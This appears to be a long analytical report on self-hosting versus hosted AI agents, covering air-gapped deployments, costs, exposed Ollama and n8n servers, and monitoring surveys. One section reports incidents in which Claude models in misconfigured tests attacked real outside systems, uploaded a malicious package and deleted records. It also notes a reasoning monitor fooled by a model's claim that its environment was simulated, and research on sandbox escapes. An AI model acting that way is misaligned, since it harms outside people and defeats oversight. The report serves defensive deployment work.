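Some organisations, such as an intelligence agency with secret files, can't allow even a network connection to the model. Until recently, they needed open weights or a model of their own. Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped sites on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). It runs on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation*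 describes as fully managed and completely isolated, both physically and logically. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* covers a separate "connected" version, which also runs Gemini on Google-managed hardware and can sit in the customer's building but has no air gap.

OpenAI has done something similar for at least one customer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research.

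Google also plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere. The partners could keep it running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and could block updates, according to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). Google has not given a launch date.

These products put the model inside the customer's boundary without giving the customer ownership of it, whereas self-hosting usually provides both. An air gap also gives the customer some of the benefit of version pinning, because no update can arrive until someone carries it in. But Google still decides which models to release for these sites. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available there in October 2026. By then Google was already selling the newer Gemini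 3.8 Flash to its connected customers.

Open weights give a disconnected customer more control over the model. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, the software company Palantir offers US agencies NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in air-gapped environments. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Google's air-gapped platform also runs open models such as Gemma and Mistral. Downloading an open model is probably the only realistic choice for a support company that wants an air gap, because Google aims its platform at defence, intelligence, critical infrastructure and other regulated customers.

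### Test environments that were online by mistake

In the best-documented isolation failures of 2026, the company running the agents owned the models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the live systems of outside organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth, from January.

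All four incidents happened during security exercises built by one outside partner, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment had left them online. TechSpot attributes the error to a misunderstanding and quotes Anthropic calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, but its testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

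Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic was running the models without the security safeguards of its released products, and their task was to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often a support agent would do anything similar.

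Telling a model that it has no internet access does not remove the access, and may make an accident worse. During an exercise, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated, and stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

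A gap in network isolation can also go unnoticed for months. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic identified the January incident only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Deployers can guard against this kind of error by testing the boundary from the inside before the agent starts, and by raising an alarm whenever outgoing traffic is headed to an unexpected address. These checks don't rely on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model argued convincingly in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

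Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but adds that secure infrastructure can only be one of several layers. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, even during routine tasks. Simple measures cut these escapes by up to 96%.

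Owning the model would not have prevented the configuration error. Self-hosters could easily make the same one, and some leave the model server open to the internet. A physical air gap is harder to breach by accident, because someone would have to plug in a cable rather than mistype a setting. An inspector can also check for the cable. This is the best safety argument for an air gap, and it applies equally to an open-weight model and to Gemini.

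Without an air gap, a deployer has to judge how far to trust its sandbox. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software proved dependable, but a proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. This is a reason to prefer established software to home-made controls. Buyers may find it hard to compare products, however. Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for anyone to judge how dependable they are.

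### What an air gap costs

An air gap would make the ticket agent very slow. Suppose an employee carries tickets in and replies out every 12 hours. A ticket waits six hours on average to go in, and its reply goes out on the next trip, 12 hours later, so the customer hears back after about 18 hours.

The agent would also work from old data, because it can't query the live payment database. The employee has to bring in a copy, which is 12 hours old by the time the corrections come out. If a colleague has refunded a customer in the meantime, the correction would refund them again, so someone has to check each correction against the live records. That check might catch other mistakes too, but with 1,000 tickets a week there would be about 70 to review on every trip. The reviewer could soon be approving them as automatically as Claude Code's users did.

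People also have to carry in everything else, including new models, product information and security patches, which slows patching further. Anything they carry in can contain planted instructions, just as an emailed ticket can. The air gap stops the agent from sending data directly to an attacker, but a reply that an employee carries out could still contain another customer's address.

Isolation can hide an agent from a company's own security staff. Cowork's virtual machine blocked the monitoring software that many companies install on employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A company running an agent inside an air gap would need a separate monitoring system and someone to watch it.

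These limits matter little for some agents, such as one that searches an archive of secret documents, because its data is already inside the isolated network and it can wait for updates. Google offers a preview of such a search service for air-gapped sites, covering text, audio and video. An agent that researches on the web or installs new software packages would lose most of its value.

### How to find out whether isolated agents have fewer accidents

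A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a boundary works. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs it had reviewed. Claude could have obtained internet access in all the others too, but Anthropic found no comparable harm in them. A deployer might therefore run thousands of tasks behind an open boundary without discovering that it was open. Publishing how often test connections from inside a supposedly closed sandbox get out would be more useful and take deployers little effort.

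Researchers could test whether isolation reduces accidents by giving the same tasks to the same open-weight model in four settings: ordinary network access, a list of allowed destinations, no network access for the tools (with the model running on a remote machine), and a full air gap. If the last two settings had similar accident rates, running the model inside the isolated environment would add little protection against accidents, though it might still improve privacy. The outside systems would have to be simulated, and given Anthropic's experience, the researchers should check that none of them are real.

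Researchers would need to count accidents per completed task, because an agent that can do less will also do less damage. They would also need to grade each accident by the money or records lost and by whether it harmed anyone outside the company, since isolation may make accidents milder without making them rarer. Detecting a fall in the accident rate from 1% of tasks to 0.5% would take about 4,700 tasks in each setting by the usual statistical standards. Break-ins at other companies are so much rarer that researchers would probably have to pool incident reports from many deployers and record which layers each one had in place and whether anyone had tested them.

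## Which deployers gain from self-hosting?

Self-hosting mainly benefits organisations that already have engineers on call and a legal, scientific or financial reason to control the model. Most small firms and individuals gain little, because they lack the staff to use that control to improve reliability and can get many of the same benefits from a hosted model for less money.

### What a deployer needs

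Controlling the model makes an agent more reliable only if the deployer meets several conditions. The table shows how the main ones apply to the ticket agent.

| Condition | A reasonable minimum | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Enough GPUs for the model and the busiest hour, plus a spare | One breakdown stops the agent |
| Staff | Two people who can patch the engine and answer an alarm | The frozen engine keeps its security flaws |
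| Regression suite | Several hundred old tickets, including requests the agent should refuse | Nobody knows what the company has frozen, or whether a patch is safe |
| Reviewed logs | A program that checks every run and a person who reads what it flags | The company has a perfect record of a failure that nobody noticed |
| Tested sandbox | Test connections from inside it, before launch and after each change | The agent may be online by mistake |
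| Authority to stop the agent | Someone on every shift who can switch it off without asking | A known fault goes on damaging records |

Only the hardware and the staff to run it are specific to self-hosting. A company using a hosted model needs the other four just as much. Having them already gives it most of the reliability that self-hosting could provide, and buying GPUs without them will not help much.

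Skilled staff are harder to find than hardware. In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026) writes that downloading and running a model is easy, but matching a hosted model's efficiency and reliability takes experts who can manage GPUs and tune the system under load. Falconer, a vice-president at the data software company Confluent, advises most companies to use a third-party host. The exceptions are companies whose core business relies on AI and that have the scale and expertise to run it.

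### How many deployers test and monitor their agents

More deployers track what their agents do than evaluate it. LangChain, which sells tools for both, found in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that nearly 89% of respondents had tools for tracking what their agents did, but only 52% ran evaluations.

Passing a test is not always enough either. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* describes a June 2026 VentureBeat survey of 157 people at companies with 100 or more employees. Half said their company had released an agent or other AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed in front of a customer. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure is only a rough guide. Another VentureBeat article, *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*, reports that 23% of companies check the quality of live answers in real time, while 51% monitor only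 whether the system is running. Monitoring only whether the system is running would not detect the ticket agent deleting payments.

Other surveys had similar results, but the companies that paid for them sell monitoring software. Dynatrace found that 41% of organisations monitored agents for drift or anomalies and 47% had people review the output, according to APMdigest. Monte Carlo (2026) surveyed 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 64% said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support.

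The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use and a survey of 306 practitioners. Amazon, Google, IBM, Intel and other companies supported the work with gifts. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no formal set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Such a team can pin a model version but has no good way to decide when to change it.

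Most of these teams made their agents reliable by restricting them. One agent writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system, and others must pass automatic checks before their changes take effect. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. This supports the competence view that a deployer's practice matters more than who runs the model, but does not prove it, because Pan and colleagues sought out working agents and did not compare them with failed ones.

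All these figures combine users of hosted and self-hosted models. Self-hosters may test more than average because they have engineers to do it, or less because those engineers are busy maintaining servers.

### How many companies run their own models

Estimates of open-weight use range from a small minority to a large majority because the surveys measure different things. Pan and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 teams they studied used closed models. The investor Tunguz surveyed 375 technical builders in 2025 and found that 70% of teams used open models in some capacity, while 11% used proprietary models alone. A team that runs a small open model to sort documents and a closed model to drive its agent would count as an open-model user in Tunguz's survey.

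Self-hosting is less common than using open weights. BestHub's *What Enterprises Are Learning from the State of Agent Engineering Report* says that about a third of the organisations in LangChain's survey invest in their own infrastructure for open models, though they may not all run agents on it.

Use of open-weight models has grown quickly since Pan and colleagues finished their interviews in November 2025. Open-weight models accounted for 7% of the tokens handled by the cloud company Vercel's AI gateway in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). But a gateway sends requests to models on other companies' machines, so this is mostly growth in third-party hosting.

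Few of these companies seem to have chosen open models to keep an agent's behaviour stable. The three teams in Pan and colleagues' study that used open models did so for reasons such as cost and rules against sharing sensitive data. BestHub gives cost, data sovereignty and regulation as reasons. Yet some teams do have the problem that pinning solves. They told Pan and colleagues that new models broke their agents' workflows, so they kept an old model running alongside the new one. Teams can do this without self-hosting by using two hosted snapshots, until the provider retires the older one.

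### Servers left open to strangers

Some self-hosters fail at the basic task of keeping strangers out. Ollama's local interface has no password protection. By default, it accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting can expose it to the internet.

Several teams have counted open Ollama servers. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses daily for a year, except for three days when collection failed. They checked only Ollama's default port (a port is a numbered connection point on a machine). SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Censys's own *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers every port. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, describes a scan by the security company Rapid7.

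| Scan | Period | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses over the year; 16,059 on the last day |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 in total; about 23,000 seen regularly |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600; 1,500 of them answered a test question |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The large totals include every address that was ever open. Half the addresses that Xu and colleagues found appeared on five days or fewer, and 26% appeared on only one. These scans found roughly 8,000 to 17,000 servers open at any one time.

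Owners who left a server open rarely updated it. For each of five security fixes, Xu and colleagues listed the addresses of servers running an older version. When they looked again at the end of the year, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Of those that still reported a version, more than nine in ten were outdated. The share of outdated servers fell for most of the fixes, mainly because new servers ran newer software. Servers that owners closed to strangers also disappeared from the scan, so the figures describe only owners who did not notice that their server was open or did not care.

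Rapid7 checked the list of installed models on each of the 7,675 open servers. On 4,209 of them (55%), it found signs that strangers had used the server, such as models loaded from unknown addresses. Some of these entries dated from June and were still there in November, though a company would have seen them if it had compared the list with what it had installed. On 55 servers, model names contained coded paths to password files and similar targets, which suggests attempted theft but doesn't prove it succeeded.

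Strangers find such servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-prevention company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request came within five hours, and 11,312 addresses made requests over four weeks. Only about 6% of those addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Most requests were for lists of models or software versions.

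These scans can't show how common carelessness is among self-hosters, because they never detect servers behind a firewall. Morgan says that about 10 million developers use Ollama every month. If each had one server, Rapid7's count would mean that fewer than one in a thousand servers was open. This comparison is rough because developers can share servers and the user figure comes from Ollama itself.

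Many of the open servers are probably not running agents. The most common model in the year-long scan was smollm2:135m, a 271-megabyte model that is too small for most serious work. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling and treats this as a sign that they can act on other systems, but it only means that an installed model supports tool calling. A harness has to provide the tools, and it may be on another machine or may not exist.

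An agent harness exposed to the internet can be more dangerous than an exposed model, because the harness stores credentials for the services it connects to. Censys (2026) reported that the number of servers exposing AI-related software grew by 63% in nine months. By July 2026 there were 267,915, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026). Of these, 113,926 ran n8n, a harness that connects AI models to services such as Slack and company databases. Among the n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76% had at least one critical flaw. These servers may well use hosted models such as GPT-6 or Claude, so choosing a hosted model does not remove this risk.

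### Costs for a small firm and a large one

Suppose a small company's agent handles 1,000 tickets a week, while a large company's agents complete 500,000 runs a week. Each run uses 50,000 tokens. The calculation assumes these prices, which a deployer should replace with its own quotes:

- $2.50 an hour to rent one GPU
- $180,000 a year for an engineer
- $3 per million tokens for a leading hosted model
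- $0.50 per million tokens for an open-weight model on a third-party host

It also assumes that one GPU can run the open-weight model at 5,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output tokens.

| Yearly cost | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.6 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Leading hosted model | $7,800 | $3.9 million |
| Open-weight model, third-party host | $1,300 | $650,000 |
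| Self-hosting: GPUs | $21,900 for one | $525,600 for 24 |
| Self-hosting: engineers | $36,000 for a fifth of one | $1,080,000 for six |
| Self-hosting: total | $57,900 | $1,605,600 |

The small company would pay over seven times as much to run the model itself as to use the leading hosted one. Its GPU would be busy less than 2% of the time. Renting the GPU for only 50 hours a week would cut the total to $42,500, which is still more than five times the hosted price. The real cost would be higher, because the total includes only a fifth of an engineer's time and the company needs two people to handle patches and alarms.

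The large company would save about $2.3 million a year compared with the leading hosted model, if the open-weight model can do the work. It would still pay about $956,000 more than a third-party host would charge for the same model, or about 4 cents per run for control of the serving stack. The small company would pay about $1.09 per ticket for the same control.

Whether $1.09 is worth paying depends on which failures self-hosting prevents. In the example of the frozen and updated agents, the provider's changes caused 140 extra failures a year on the same number of tickets. If self-hosting prevented all of them, the small company would pay about $360 more per prevented failure than it would with the leading hosted model, and the open-weight model might make ordinary mistakes more often. That price would be too high to prevent a wrong address but reasonable to prevent the deletion of a customer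 account.

Self-hosting compares better on cost when runs are longer. Lee, head of Datasaur, which builds private AI for regulated businesses, told The Enterprise AI Show that an agent's task can use 3 million tokens, compared with 2,000 for a chatbot query. At 3 million tokens a run, the small company's bill for the leading hosted model would be $468,000. Two GPUs and the same share of an engineer would cost $79,800, close to the $78,000 a third-party host would charge. A small firm whose agents write software all day may have a financial case for self-hosting that a small support desk lacks.

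These figures depend heavily on how busy the GPUs are. A host with many customers can keep its machines busy at all hours, while one company's demand falls at night. In VentureBeat's survey, 86% of companies said their GPUs ran at half capacity or less. The large company in the example also uses only about a third of its GPU capacity, because it needs spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns.

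Reproducibility would cost the large company about $180,000 more in GPUs each year if its deterministic engine took 34% longer, the average that SGLang's developers reported. The small company would pay nothing extra, because its GPU is idle most of the time and could probably handle requests one at a time.

### Defence, banks and hospitals

Defence bodies and national laboratories have the strongest case, because they often have to keep their data on isolated networks anyway. They already pay for secure buildings and cleared staff and accept slow updates, so a stable model adds little cost. Los Alamos gets isolation and a stable model by running o3 on its classified network. But OpenAI owns the model, so the laboratory's agreement with the company determines whether it can see the full reasoning and keep the model. An agency that installs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models through Palantir can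 get pinning, logging, isolation and reproducibility.

A large bank could gain a good deal from all four benefits. Its auditors may want to rerun a credit decision, it has to keep records for years, and it has enough work to keep its GPUs busy. Its costs would resemble those of the large company above, and it would also need time to approve every change. Banks rarely publish how they run their agents, though. Pan and colleagues made all their case studies anonymous, and Datasaur describes one client only as a leading bank of global importance.

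Some organisations that handle medical data protect it with contracts instead of their own hardware. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues has an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, and its agreement with the model provider forbids training on patients' records. The agreement addresses that privacy risk at almost no cost, but the records still go to the provider. A hospital that can't allow that needs a model on its own premises. Unless it belongs to a large group with its own engineers, it will probably have to buy a managed system. That would give it isolation but leave much of the version pinning and logging to the supplier.

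Being in a regulated industry doesn't make an organisation good at running agents. In DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* of 413 people in highly regulated industries, 94% of organisations had operating problems after they deployed agents. That figure may overstate the difficulty, because DataRobot sells a platform for managing AI and the category of operating problems is broad enough to include trivial ones.

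### Research groups and software companies

Research groups can get reproducibility for less money than other deployers because they can rent GPUs only for the length of an experiment. Four GPUs for two weeks would cost $3,360 at the price above. They also have no users waiting for replies at night, and a slow deterministic engine only delays their results. Self-hosting lets them investigate why replies vary, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Qwen3-235B, whereas a customer of a hosted model could only have counted the different replies. However, results from an open-weight model may not apply to the closed models that most agents use.

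The best match for the conditions is one of Pan and colleagues' unnamed teams, which maintains its company's computing infrastructure. The team fine-tuned an open model on GPUs the company already owned, because a hosted model would have cost too much at its volume. Its agent explores freely, unlike those of the other 19 teams, but only inside a sandbox, and automated tests check its changes. The company also already had the engineers and a quick way to tell whether the agent was right, so it had to add little to benefit from owning the model.

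AT&T may be a named example of the same kind. Lee says that companies like it now run a growing share of their AI work on their own infrastructure. Lee's company, which sells software for this, attributes the shift to compliance, intellectual property protection and cost. This is evidence that large firms can run their own models, but not that their agents fail less often.

### Small firms and individuals

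A small firm can download a model and freeze it in an afternoon, but it then has to maintain everything around the model. For example, Cornelißen warns that Ollama's own example for Docker, a common program for running software in containers, makes the server reachable from other machines. Adding a rule to ufw, a popular Linux firewall, does not block this access, because Docker routes traffic around the firewall. An owner who followed the instructions and set up the firewall could reasonably believe the server was private. The correct setting is only a few characters longer, but the firm needs someone who knows about it.

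Some models that appear to be local actually run in Ollama's cloud. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the open servers listed at least one. Strangers may have added some of these entries, and an entry does not prove that anyone uses the model. An owner who uses one sends data to another company and depends on that company's servers, which defeats the purpose of self-hosting. Ollama has a setting that turns its cloud models off.

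Individuals who run a personal agent at home mostly gain privacy and the ability to work offline. OpenClaw, a personal agent program, was the second most exposed AI product in Censys's 2026 count, after n8n. A home user's copy of a model stays the same until the user replaces it. However, six of the ten most common model names that Xu and colleagues found ended in "latest", a label that can later point to a newer version. Someone who reinstalls a computer and downloads the model again may therefore get a different model under the same name.

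Home users also rarely have anyone to review logs or notice a fault while they sleep. If the agent can read their email and spend their money, limits on its permissions protect them more than the choice of model does. The same applies to employees who install a model on their work computers. Morgan reports that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama on some desktops. A company can't count on local logs or frozen versions if its engineers don't manage those installations.

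### Open weights on a third-party host

Third-party hosts offer the cost benefits of self-hosting without the work, as Falconer argues. But Falconer overstates how much control they offer, since monitoring has detected about one change per endpoint per year at these hosts.

The fintech company that Morgan describes had spent 60% of its annual budget in three months, mostly because engineers chose the most expensive models by default. It then cut its token costs by 30% by sending most routine engineering work to open models and keeping leading closed models for complex problems. A company can do the same through a third-party host, without buying hardware.

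### Who gets which benefit, and cheaper alternatives

In the table, "on paper" means that the deployer could have the benefit but usually lacks the staff or habits to use it.

| Deployer | Pinning | Logging | Isolation | Reproducibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence bodies, national laboratories | Yes | Yes with open weights; otherwise depends on the contract | Yes, including an air gap | Yes with open weights and a deterministic engine | Cleared staff, slow updates |
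| Large banks | Yes | Yes, if someone reviews the logs | Yes | Yes, with a deterministic engine | Engineers, approval of changes |
| Most hospitals | Partly, through a supplier | Partly, through a supplier | Yes | On paper | Managed system |
| Research groups | Yes | Yes | Seldom needed | Yes | Short GPU rentals |
| Software firms with platform teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more GPUs | Engineers |
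| Small firms | On paper | On paper | On paper | On paper | Engineers they don't have |
| Individuals | Until they update or reinstall | On paper | On paper | Seldom useful | Their own time |
| Customers of third-party hosts | Model name only | Full reasoning from some hosts | Tools only | No | Price per token |

Deployers who should not self-host can still get part of each benefit:

- **Pinning.** Use a dated snapshot and a pinned harness, and test each successor early. Comparing two versions on 390 shared tickets would use about 39 million tokens, or $117 at the prices above.
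- **Logging.** Save every request, reply and tool result on the company's own storage.
- **Isolation.** Run the tools in a sandbox with a short list of allowed destinations and short-lived credentials.
- **A fallback.** Keep a second model, from another company, that has passed the same tests.
- **A copy of the weights.** Customers of a third-party host can download the model they use. Renting a GPU for two hours a month to check the host's answers against this copy would cost about $60 a year, and the company could move to its own machines later if its needs changed.
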